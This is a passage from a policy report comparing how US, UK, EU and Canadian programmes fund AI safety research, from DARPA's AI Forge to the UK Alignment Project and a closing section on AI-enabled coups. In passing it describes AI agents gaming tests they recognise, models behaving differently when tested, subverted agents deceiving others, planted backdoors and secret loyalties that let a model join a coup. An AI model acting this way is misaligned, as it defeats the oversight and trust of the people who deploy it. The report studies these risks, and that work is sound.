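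Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition. According to *About AI Forge*, a site run by GovSignals, which operates the programme's platform, a university first submits a five-page abstract. The governing council invites some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates subcontracts with them. In late August 2026, the site listed no active projects and no published outcomes. No awards appear to have been announced since then, so for now any conclusion about AI Forge can only be based on its call.

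#### How much money is involved

DARPA's announcements give no total budget for AI Forge. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), its request to universities, DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year. If that means five to ten awards at the first cycle's maximum of $1.5 million each, the programme would spend $7.5 million to $15 million a year on university research. That is comparable to the $10 million a year NSF planned for its earlier programme. The estimate leaves out computing, which need not fit under the cap and could be a large part of the cost.

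A national security justification may not protect fundamental research from cuts. *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), shows total spending on research, development and testing rising from $210 billion in 2026 to a requested $344 billion in 2027. The department wants to spend the extra money mostly on building things, and basic research would fall by 11%, from $2.40 billion to $2.14 billion. The Army has three research lines named for AI and machine learning, which totalled $68 million in 2026. It requested nothing for any of them in 2027, though it may have moved that work under other headings.

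NSF has also moved its part of the programme to a different directorate. The 2023 call came from the computer science directorate, but the National Science Foundation's *NSF and DARPA release new report and RFI* comes from the directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships. In its budget request, the National Science Foundation's *Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP)*, that directorate promises to "out-compete foreign adversaries", but the 2026 request kept its AI funding at $72.23 million, the same as in 2024.

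### Where the 15 dangers lie

DARPA describes the danger behind each challenge in enough detail to apply the two-question test of whether the danger would remain with a trusted controller and whether it would remain with an obedient system. DARPA assumes that the controller, here the military operator, is trustworthy.

| Area | What the research should achieve | Danger DARPA describes | Source of the danger |
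|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predict and explain a model's behaviour | Operators cannot tell how a model will act under stress | System |
| Interpretability | Trace failures that build up over many steps | The original cause is hard to find afterwards | System |
| Interpretability | Produce explanations automatically | Explanations sound right but are false | System |
| Interpretability | Make agents' decisions traceable | Agents make flawed plans and take unsafe actions | System |
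| Interpretability | Check scientific work done by AI | Experts cannot tell whether results are correct | System |
| Control | Make models follow the operator's intent | Training teaches the wrong goal | System |
| Control | Know where every part of a system came from | Faults spread from one AI-made part to the next | System |
| Control | Keep agents within set limits | Agents' goals diverge from the operator's | System |
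| Control | Correct agents while they work | Agents depart from what the operator intended | System |
| Control | Make tests predict real performance | Agents game tests that they recognise | System |
| Robustness | Withstand corrupted training data | Somebody plants a backdoor | Depends |
| Robustness | Resist attackers who adapt | Attackers probe a system until they find a weakness | Depends |
| Robustness | Protect groups of agents | A subverted agent deceives the others | Depends |
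| Robustness | Protect systems that keep learning | Attackers slowly corrupt what a system learns | Depends |
| Robustness | Measure resistance to attack | Officials approve a system on poor evidence | Depends |

Ten of the 15 dangers lie in the system. A well-meaning operator would face all ten, and none would remain if the system did exactly what the operator wanted. Classifying the other five depends on who counts as the controller, as with the ministry that has a backdoored foreign model. If the operator is the controller, all 15 dangers lie in the system, but if the attacker is, five of them lie with the controller.

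Checking AI-made science is the least certain of the ten challenges. An unintentional mistake in chemistry is not the kind of misbehavior that worries people about misalignment, although the same methods might catch an AI that falsified its results on purpose. Without this challenge, nine of the 15 would still concern dangers in the system on any reading.

The number of challenges in each area does not show how much money that area will receive. If the governing council awards five projects in a cycle, all five could be about resisting attackers. DARPA asked the universities to rank the three areas by interest, and those rankings would be a better guide to what they will propose, but DARPA does not plan to publish the replies.

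DARPA also uses the heading "control" more broadly than the research field does. It covers any way of making AI systems "reliably execute human intent", including giving a model the right goals in the first place. Only two of the five control challenges, on keeping agents within limits and correcting them while they work, clearly match the narrower meaning. A database that labelled every project under this heading as control research could easily double the field's apparent funding from AI Forge.

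### Does a favoured controller starve research on the system?

AI Forge is strong evidence against the simplest form of the claim that focusing on who controls AI takes money away from research on how systems behave. People who worry about misalignment might expect that effect, but AI Forge asks universities to work mostly on dangers that would arise whoever was in charge, even though it serves a particular controller and mentions American dominance on its first page of argument. An army has even more reason than most customers to object to an agent with its own goals.

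AI Forge arguably uses, to some extent, a system framing with a national justification added. DARPA gives a national reason for doing the research, but the dangers it lists are hardly specific to one country. China's military would probably want most of the ten system challenges solved too.

The guide's preference for operator control does affect what it omits, though. None of the 15 challenges deals with an operator who gives a terrible order. If an official told an agent to help spy on political opponents, every advance in making agents follow the operator's intent would make that order more likely to succeed, and nothing on DARPA's list would help the agent refuse. Some of the research could help indirectly, since DARPA wants verifiable records of what systems do so that people can assign responsibility for failures. But DARPA describes those records as a tool for operators, who couldn't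 be relied on to preserve evidence against themselves.

The earlier formula for the chance of disaster, (1 − p) + pb, makes the trade-off clearer. With p as the chance that operators keep control and b as the chance that they then abuse it, the formula is equivalent to

1 − p(1 − b)

so each extra point of p lowers the chance of disaster by (1 − b) points. If b is 10%, raising p by five points removes 4.5 points of risk. If b is 50%, the same technical progress removes only 2.5 points. Research that helps operators keep control is still worth something to a person who distrusts them, but only about half as much.

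That assumes b stays the same, which it might not. People may be more willing to abuse an AI system if they are confident it will obey. If research raised p from 70% to 80% while b rose from 30% to 39%, the chance of disaster would stay at about 51%. Nobody has measured how much reliability encourages abuse. A funder who cared about both dangers would at least want some research on limiting what operators can do, but AI Forge has no challenge on this.

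NSF's 2023 call did not include one either. NSF assumed a developer who wanted a safe system but did not know how to build it. Both programmes have this gap, so the change from a system framing to a trusted military operator did not create it.

### Does serving the military narrow the research?

AI Forge may well produce narrower research than its topics suggest. DARPA wants "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that help particular people do particular jobs. It repeatedly asks for safeguards that do not reduce a system's performance on its mission. If a researcher found that an agent was safe only when it worked much more slowly, the project might be considered unsuccessful even if the finding was important.

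The clearest case is a challenge about AI systems that keep learning after release. Attackers could gradually corrupt such systems, and one response would be not to use them in war. DARPA rules this out on the grounds that the benefits of continual learning "outweigh the risks". An applicant may look for ways to make such systems safer, but whether to build them is settled before the research starts. Someone with a system framing would probably want that question left open.

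The short schedule may narrow the work even more. A first-cycle team gets up to $1.5 million for 12 months, while the largest NSF grants spread the same sum over as much as four years. AI Forge researchers can therefore spend up to four times as much each year, but a project will end long before a doctoral student who joins it graduates. A team that already has people, software and early results can use a year well, but one with a strange new idea about how models form goals probably can't, and it must still give the governing council a demonstration at the end.

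DARPA's limit of one proposal per university also favours safe choices. A university with eight good groups has to choose one, and its administrators may prefer a professor with defence experience to a young researcher whose main interest is deceptive models. Researchers who aren't chosen can still join another university's bid as partners. NSF had no such limit, and the University of Pennsylvania led two of the 11 projects it funded.

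Nonprofit research organisations were eligible in 2023 but cannot lead an AI Forge project now. This excludes some of the people best qualified for the work, since Redwood Research, which pioneered control research, is a nonprofit. A university may bring in partners if Riverside approves them, but national laboratories and federally funded research centres may not take part at all.

The rules on nationality are stricter too, though DARPA relaxed them. In June it expected to limit all key research staff to US citizens and permanent residents. By the first cycle, someone on an H-1B work visa could serve as a technical lead, but not as a principal or co-principal investigator. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, had to submit a written justification and identity documents and get approval before the pitch stage. A large share of AI researchers at American universities are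 foreign, so these rules could change who applies, even among researchers who are eligible.

Wider checks by the Pentagon add to this effect. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reported that the department would use AI to examine funded professors' ties to China, and that experts feared the AI would misunderstand research partnerships. Li and colleagues did not study AI safety, but their finding that American scientists with Chinese co-authors lost federal money after tensions rose is a reason to take the effect seriously.

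Other parts of AI Forge suggest a broader research aim. DARPA wants a "broadly applicable causal science of model behavior", and says that work on control should prepare for "future, more capable AI systems". The first cycle's terms describe the projects as fundamental research, which universities are normally free to publish, and encourage universities to release their results under a permissive open-source licence. NSF had no comparable rule for software in 2023. A working method for finding a model's hidden goals, if released on these terms, would be available to a civilian hospital, an AI company or a rival army. But each university's contract will set the final terms, and DARPA has asked whether limits on publication tend to delay universities' signatures.

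Unlike the earlier programme, AI Forge also offers access to the most capable models and the computers to study them. In DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), programme manager Matthew Marge argues that some research is hard to do without both the scale of a company and the patience of a university. He is probably right about interpretability, where a result from a small model may not hold in a large one. If the access is good, it could matter more than the difference between $1 million and $1.5 million.

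The objection seems right about the time allowed and the people eligible, but only partly right about the subjects. A year-long project that ends with a demonstration favours tools over understanding. But the programme used for comparison spent most of its known money on robots, vehicles and the like, and the military's list of subjects is closer than that to what researchers worried about misaligned models have been asking for.

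### The second cycle

DARPA promised to revise its challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in four areas for the second cycle, down from 15 in three areas.

| Area | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Assurance | – | 2 |

Assurance is a new heading for mostly old subjects. One of its two challenges, on verifying scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, was the fifth interpretability challenge in the first cycle. The other, on justifying trust in a system as its mission and conditions change, resembles an earlier control challenge on predicting performance. A chart of AI Forge challenges by area would show interpretability losing more than half of its challenges, but part of that drop comes from moving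 one challenge to assurance.

By the two-question test, seven of the nine challenges now concern dangers in the system, compared with ten of 15 before. How to classify the two on adversarial robustness still depends on who counts as the controller. This count is less reliable than the first because the second-cycle list gives only a short title and a question for each area, and the rise from 67% to 78% is too small to mean much. But it does not support the idea that the military sponsors, who launched the programme with some talk of misalignment, would quickly turn it into one about foreign attackers.

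The second cycle adds a separate challenge on controlling AI that does research and development by itself. In the first cycle, this was only an example within a broader challenge, in which DARPA imagined an AI scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior". Autonomous AI research is a central worry for people who think the danger lies in the AI system itself, because an AI that helps build its successors might pass on its faults. It is also a practical concern for any military that wants faster research.

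The goal for interpretability has become more practical in the second cycle. In June, DARPA described it as making AI systems' behaviour, decisions and effects understandable to people. The goal is now for operators to detect failures "early enough to act", find the cause and correct it. This change supports the worry about narrowing. An alarm that gives ten minutes' warning would meet the need for early detection even if its makers did not understand why it worked, though the need to find causes should sustain some of the deeper research.

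### When the developer is the feared controller

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reverses the usual positions, because the feared controller is an American company that makes the AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026.

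The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In mid-November the appeals ruling still stood, and Anthropic was seeking a rehearing.

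Anthropic and the Pentagon each saw a risk in the other controlling the model. Anthropic worried about what the military might do with a model that obeyed it, while the Pentagon worried that a model might obey Anthropic instead. Either could happen even if the model had not learned a wrong goal. If Claude refused to help with a weapon because Anthropic had trained it to refuse, it would be working as its developer intended but failing the military, its operator.

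The guide for AI Forge's first cycle shows little sign of the dispute. This fear might be expected to produce research on whether a supplier has built its own preferences into a model. Such research would fit naturally under the challenge on knowing where a system's parts came from, which includes the question "What exactly is running?" But DARPA's examples are faulty data made by AI and unchecked updates to code, and none involves a supplier that deliberately keeps influence over its model.

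There is also no sign so far that the designation changed funding for safety research. A ban on selling to the military would affect Anthropic's own safety research only by reducing the company's income. A more direct effect could come through AI Forge's promise of access to leading models. If university teams could not use Claude in work for the Pentagon, they would use the same grants to study much the same questions on other companies' models. DARPA has not named the companies involved, so it is unclear whether Claude was ever among the models offered.

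## The malicious user: British funding after the move from safety to security

While American officials worried about rival states and disobedient suppliers, the British government based its public case for AI safety research on the threat from malicious users. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. If the way governments describe who controls AI affects which research they fund, British grants should then have moved towards research on misuse by criminals and terrorists, and away from research on AI systems that misbehave by themselves.

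### What changed in February 2025

The UK government explained the new name in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Most of these dangers come from whoever controls the AI.

Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes such as using AI to make images of child abuse. The institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement gave no budget or staff numbers for the criminal misuse team.

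Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He repeated the list of dangers, said his department's other programmes would deal with bias, and said he had told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". But he ended with a system framing, citing an international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to warn that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this.

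The press release is less explicit about misaligned AI than the letter. Someone who read only the press release would conclude that the government was now concerned entirely with who controls AI, but the letter clearly includes both concerns. The government had shifted its emphasis to malicious users, at least when addressing a security audience, but had not abandoned the idea that an AI system could be dangerous whoever used it.

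### The government's reasons and the objections

Some of the reasons were economic. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised growth from AI, but argued that Britain could not have that growth without reducing the risks. In his letter to Onwurah, he added that the new name matched what the public expected of such an institute.

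He also insisted that the change was small. In a written statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he said the new name better reflected priorities that the team had "always focused on". The press release quotes him promising that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed that it had concentrated on security from the start.

If they were right, little changed except the name. But these assurances are weak evidence by themselves, because Kyle had reason to tell a security conference that something had changed and the institute's researchers that nothing had.

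Some critics believed the first message. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* said the institute would stop focusing on "the risks of AI", bias and free speech, and turn to cybersecurity and crime. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* pointed out that "safety" had also covered misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society.

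Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, had a different worry. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would examine military uses of AI, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could get systems approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute also relies on agreements with AI companies for access to the models it tests. Khlaaf's objection would therefore apply even if the institute's research topics stayed the same.

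### The budget under the new name

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the institute until the summer of 2026. In October 2025, it published spending plans for the rest of the decade (DSIT, 2025). The plans also cover the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of high-risk science.

| Financial year | UK institute | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | £66 million | £184 million |
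| 2026–27 | £60 million | £220 million |
| 2027–28 | £60 million | £300 million |
| 2028–29 | £60 million | £300 million |
| 2029–30 | £60 million | £400 million |
| Change over the period | −9% | +117% |

The institute's budget falls after the first year and then stays flat. With inflation at 2%, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy as much as about £55 million did in 2025–26, so the real cut is closer to 16%. Of the nine organisations and programmes in DSIT's plans, only the institute and Britain's contribution to EU research schemes would receive less at the end of the period than at the beginning. DSIT described the institute's money as enough to "maintain current operations".

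Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the institute would get £240 million. That total covers four years, so its annual funding stays at £60 million.

A name that emphasised crime and national security therefore did not bring the institute a growing budget, though it may have prevented a deeper cut. DSIT's plans begin in 2025–26, after the institute was renamed, so they can't show what happened to the budget when the name changed. In 2023 the government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute, but as a single sum, so it can't serve as a yearly baseline.

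Actual spending is harder to trace than planned spending. DSIT's annual report and accounts (2026) call the £240 million "continued investment", but their chart of the department's spending lists ARIA and not the institute. ARIA spent £152 million in 2025–26, well below the £184 million planned, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs. The institute could have underspent by a similar proportion, and the chart would not show it.

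The plans may not survive anyway. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT and, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, moved the institute to the Cabinet Office along with responsibility for AI strategy and the civil service's own use of AI. This is some evidence that ministers don't see the institute mainly as a crime-fighting body, since the Home Office would then have been a more natural place for it.

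### Three grant schemes

The institute's grants are better evidence than its total budget, because each scheme has published topics. One scheme dates from before the renaming and two from after it.

| Scheme | Announced | Total | Most per project | Topics | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | May 2024 | £8.5 million planned, £4 million of it in the first phase | £200,000 | Safe use of AI in infrastructure and public services | 20 |
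| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £200,000 | Safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience | No published list on the institute's grants page |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million, later £27 million | £1 million | Alignment and control | 60 |

The Systemic Safety Grants funded research on what happens when hospitals, banks and power grids start to depend on AI. The sums in the table come from Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000, which would use up the first £4 million if every project received the maximum. The institute's *Grants* page mentions no second phase, so the scheme may have stopped at less than half its planned size.

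The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the renaming, and its publicity closely followed the new framing. DSIT wanted "clear, tangible security solutions", and Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described a £5 million programme on subjects critical to national security, such as misuse. But two of the four research areas listed in Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, alignment and control, deal with dangers from AI systems themselves. BABL AI's *UK Launches £5M AI Security Challenge Fund to Tackle Critical Risks* quotes Hogarth describing the fund in terms of both resilience against misuse and "maintaining human control over autonomous systems". The fund also still covered societal resilience, so TechRadar's concern about the wider effects of AI was only partly borne out.

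The malicious user is almost absent from the Alignment Project. The official call, the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, invites research on "risks from misaligned systems". The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them (control), and designing systems that do not attempt them (alignment). Together they present the AI system itself as the source of risk as clearly as any government call for safety research does, and they came from an institute that had removed "safety" from its name five months earlier.

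#### How much the mix of grants changed

If the Challenge Fund split its £5 million equally among its four topics, alignment and control would have received £2.5 million from it, plus £27 million from the Alignment Project. Their total would be £29.5 million, compared with £2.5 million for safeguards and societal resilience. Before the renaming, the institute's only grant scheme had no money specifically for alignment or control. The institute's grants therefore shifted strongly toward alignment and control, even though its public framing moved from safety to security.

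The shift is smaller than it looks, partly because the £27 million is not all British public money. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, a fifth of the fund and almost half of the £12 million added after the launch. More than a dozen other backers contributed unpublished amounts of money or computing. British taxpayers therefore paid at most £21.4 million, and probably much less.

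The grants also don't account for most of the institute's work. If that £21.4 million were spread over two years, it would come to £10.7 million a year, about a sixth of the institute's budget. Most of the rest presumably pays for its own staff and computers, and the published budget does not divide that money between misuse and misalignment. DSIT singled out one achievement of the institute in 2025–26, a report on what advanced models can do in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology. Those areas would concern somebody worried about malicious users. The new framing may have influenced the institute's in-house testing more than its grants.

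The growth may also be temporary. When ministers announced the first awards in February 2026, they promised a second round that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", without giving a reason, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A single round of 60 projects could support many researchers until 2028 and then leave them looking for another funder.

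### What the Alignment Project pays for

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Institute staff shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries, so roughly one application in 13 succeeded. If all the money went to grants, the average would be £450,000, more than twice the maximum in the two earlier schemes.

Six of the 60 projects have public descriptions detailed enough to classify. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three to illustrate the programme's range. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more, and the ELLIS Institute (2026), a research institute in Germany, describes the sixth.

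| Project | Research type | Danger it addresses | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Alignment, with reasoning that people can inspect | A model learns to deceive or pursue hidden aims | System |
| Mechanism and information design (Yale, MIT) | Alignment and control | A model adapts to its users in unwanted ways | System |
| Predictable training (Stanford) | Alignment | Training settles on a misaligned model that nobody foresaw | System |
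| A mathematical model of misalignment (Stanford) | Alignment theory | Training produces a catastrophically misaligned system | System |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Stanford) | Alignment | An agent learns from data that misrepresent what people want | System |
| Test awareness (ELLIS Institute) | Evaluations, useful for control | A model recognises a test and behaves differently | System |

None of the six is mainly about criminals or terrorists. The sample is small, and the institute and the universities chose which projects to publicise, so it can't show how common each type of research is among all 60. But the call accepted only research on misaligned systems, so few of the other 54 are likely to be about anything else.

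The projects use widely different methods. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, wants to build an AI system in two parts. One part proposes hypotheses and the other checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, on the theory that a system with no aims of its own has little reason to deceive anyone. The system also tracks where its information came from, to reduce the chance of learning bad behaviour from text on the internet.

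The Yale and MIT economists study rules and incentives. They ask how an AI system's behaviour changes as it adapts to a user's preferences, and what designers can achieve by controlling its memory. A developer can make an AI agent forget a conversation, which an employer cannot do with an employee, and this allows some arrangements that economists have had little reason to study.

Many different models can fit the same data equally well, and developers cannot predict which one training will produce. Researchers on the Stanford training project are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, whose results follow a known probability distribution. If it works in large models, developers might be able to estimate how likely training is to produce a bad solution, and perhaps avoid it.

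Some of this work would be useful even if nobody were concerned about alignment. The new optimiser might also make training faster and models better, and the researchers plan to test for both. Its designers had developed the approach before they joined the programme, as Myers's findings would predict. The institute wanted outsiders, including people who had "never considered this topic before", but some of them will describe their existing interests in the language of alignment. Relabelling can therefore exaggerate the growth of research on misaligned AI as easily as that of research on foreign threats. The £27 million is better read as an upper limit on spending on new work.

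The ELLIS Institute's project would help both people who worry about AI systems themselves and people who worry about malicious users. Its grant will pay five researchers full-time for two years to study models' ability to recognise tests. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test is itself dangerous. An official concerned only with terrorists would need the same research, because a model might hide its knowledge of chemical weapons from the people checking whether it could help someone make them.

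The institute and philanthropies already seem to be funding the same research. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on improving models' behaviour through a stage between initial training and final adjustments, lists grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving.

### Who chose the subjects

Ministers announced the Alignment Project, but specialists at the AI Security Institute worked out what it should fund. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on alignment at both companies. Its alignment team published the list of research areas and favoured subjects it thought AI safety researchers were neglecting. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted applicant would also spend four weeks revising the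 proposal with a member of staff. The team therefore influenced the contents of the projects as well as the topics of the call.

A board of seven outside experts guides the programme's direction. Its members include Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research; Zico Kolter, who is on the board of OpenAI; and Sydney Levine, who works at Google DeepMind. The three other academics are a cryptographer, a theoretical computer scientist and a psychologist.

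The seventh is Bengio, who had unusual influence on British policy in this field. His view of where the danger lies seems to have mattered at several stages. He led the report that Kyle cited for the danger from models themselves, he advises the programme that responded to that danger, and he founded one of the organisations it funds. The institute's account of the selection describes assessments by expert reviewers and a moderation board, but not the advisers, so there is no reason to think that Bengio chose his own project.

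In early 2026 the institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to *AI Security Institute*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. The institute announced its 60 alignment grants while he held the post, which suggests that security officials do not inevitably prefer research on hostile states and criminals.

Companies also had some influence, though probably less over which subjects were funded than their money might suggest. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the project from the beginning, but OpenAI and Microsoft joined only after the institute had published its research areas and received the applications. The timing does not resolve Khlaaf's concern about independence, because the institute takes research money from OpenAI and also tests OpenAI's models. The conflict would be more serious if OpenAI's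 money paid for those tests.

#### When a minister does change the subject

A comparison with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, makes the role of specialists clearer. In July 2025, the month the Alignment Project opened, Kyle wrote to the chair of the institute's board. He proposed shifting its focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability, according to a government answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). The government was answering a member of the House of Lords who had asked what would happen to funding for research unrelated to defence.

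Kyle spoke of security to both institutes, but he asked only the Turing Institute to reorganise its research around security. He gave the AI Security Institute its new name, added a team and excluded one group of subjects, but left its researchers to decide most of the rest of their work.

### Why the grants did not match the speeches

One explanation is that "security" is broad enough to cover both framings. In the call, the institute asked for ways to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security". An AI system that escapes its developer's control threatens people's security in the ordinary sense, even if no enemy directed it. On this view, the new name and the new grants never conflicted much, and only readers who equated security with crime expected them to.

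Another explanation is that the government emphasized fraud and child abuse to win support for an institute whose staff cared more about misaligned AI. Voters already worry about those crimes, while misaligned AI takes longer to explain. This would resemble the letters to the US Congress in which supporters of NIST changed their justification but kept their request. The explanation fits Kyle's promise that the work would not change, but without internal records it remains a guess about motives.

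The February 2026 announcement complicates both explanations, because ministers had a different justification by then. They presented alignment as a way to build public trust in AI, which would encourage people to adopt it and lead to quicker medical scans and new jobs. The announcement contains much less about criminals than the one in Munich. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". This argument is commercial, but it also relies on a system framing, since people would hardly trust AI that might act against its users.

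Other ministers mentioned both dangers. In October 2025, an answer in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) listed criminal misuse and "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was supporting alignment "in particular", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The institute had already made the grants by then, so the minister's words may have followed the spending rather than caused it.

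The British case is strong evidence that a controller framing doesn't automatically take money away from research on the system, but much weaker evidence that the new framing helped such research. The project opened only five months after the renaming with nine outside backers, including organisations in Canada and the United States, so staff may well have been planning it before February. A draft from 2024 would suggest that the name made no difference. If the Treasury had refused the money until the institute adopted a security mission, the new name would be partly responsible for the funding.

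Researchers on bias and free speech have the best case that the renaming hurt them. We can infer little from their loss about interpretability, evaluations of dangerous behaviour or control research, and Kyle said that other programmes would cover the work on bias. But this is the clearest British example of a new framing excluding a subject.

### British money outside the institute

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is larger than the Alignment Project and began before the institute changed its name. ARIA budgeted £59 million for it (listed as $74 million in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*) and began inviting proposals in 2024. It aims to build a "gatekeeper" that checks actions proposed by another AI system. Researchers would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a precise description of what must not happen there. The gatekeeper would allow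 an action only with a proof that, according to the model, the chance of harm stays below an agreed limit.

This is mostly a system framing, because even a well-meaning grid operator could not otherwise be sure what a very capable AI would do. The gatekeeper would also block a saboteur's instructions, like a monitor in control research, unless the saboteur could switch it off. Its other weakness is that the model of the world may be inaccurate, in which case a proof about the model would guarantee nothing about the actual grid.

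Parliament set up ARIA to be more independent of ministers than most research funders, and ARIA's staff chose the programme a year before Kyle's speech in Munich. ARIA also backs the Alignment Project. The two largest public programmes for British safety research both concentrated on the behaviour of AI systems. One came from an agency designed to resist changes in political language, and the other from specialists inside an institute that had just been through such a change.

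The planned doubling of ARIA's budget does not necessarily mean a similar increase in safety funding, because ARIA supports many unrelated fields and DSIT's plans do not break down ARIA's budget by programme.

### Europe and Canada

The European Commission funded work under both framings. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts, worth about €9 million in total, to provide technical help in enforcing the EU's AI Act against providers of the most capable models. It divided the tender into six lots, one each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; wider risks to society; and software for testing AI agents.

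The weapons and cyber lots mainly cover malicious users, while the loss-of-control lot covers the system itself. Manipulation could be either, since a model might deceive people because a propagandist told it to or because deception earned high ratings in training. A budget divided into lots is much easier to check than a general promise to study AI security. The division also makes it harder for an official alarmed about cyber-attacks to move the loss-of-control money unnoticed. But the Commission is buying risk assessments and tests for a regulator, so contractors have less freedom than Alignment Project researchers to investigate why training produces a misaligned model.

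Canada kept the word "safety" in the name of its Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, around a tenth of the British institute's budget, so the two institutes' ambitions are bound to differ somewhat, whatever their governments believe about the source of the danger.

The Canadian institute is also an original backer of the Alignment Project, as is CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Australia's AI Safety Institute joined later. The project's pages do not give the size of their contributions, so it is not possible to compare how much each government spends on research into misaligned systems. But funders with "safety" in their names are supporting the same 60 projects as the British institute, which replaced that word with "security". If the difference in framing had produced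 a different research agenda, they would have had good reason to start their own fund.

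## Concentrated power: philanthropic grants

Governments have little reason to pay for research on stopping their own leaders from abusing AI, and neither AI Forge nor the Alignment Project invites it. Philanthropies are freer to fund this work. Some worry that a company, a faction within a government or a small group could use AI to seize power, or to entrench power it already has. Such groups might have lawful access to the best systems, so measures that keep AI away from criminals and rival states would not stop them.

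### How AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in *AI-enabled coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. They start by forecasting that AI will surpass the best human experts at the skills that matter most for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

One objection is that even a brilliant plan needs robots, drones or people to carry it out, and a company that started building its own army would attract attention. The objection is weaker for a president or a general, who already has an army. Davidson and his co-authors consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects the most likely plotters, and they think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

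Even dictators rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, as *AI-enabled coups* points out, and those people can refuse. If AI systems did their jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent. But a government would first have to hand over much of its army and administration to AI, and legislators, judges and officers might have years to object. They might not object, since each replacement could save money or keep soldiers out of danger, and nobody would want to fall behind a rival's army. This is plausible, but the danger would still depend partly on purchases that a legislature can see and refuse to fund.

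A small group would also need control of the AI, and *AI-enabled coups* describes three ways to get it. The most direct is to deploy systems that openly obey one leader. A legislature could require military AI to refuse unlawful orders, but the law would help only if someone independent could check that the systems refuse them.

Insiders at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty. *AI-enabled coups* gives the example of a military robot that passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup. The plotters would have to hide their work from colleagues, and they could hardly rehearse the coup to check that the robot would take part. Experiments with small models have shown that a narrow loyalty can survive questioning, but helping a conspiracy for months without revealing it is much harder.

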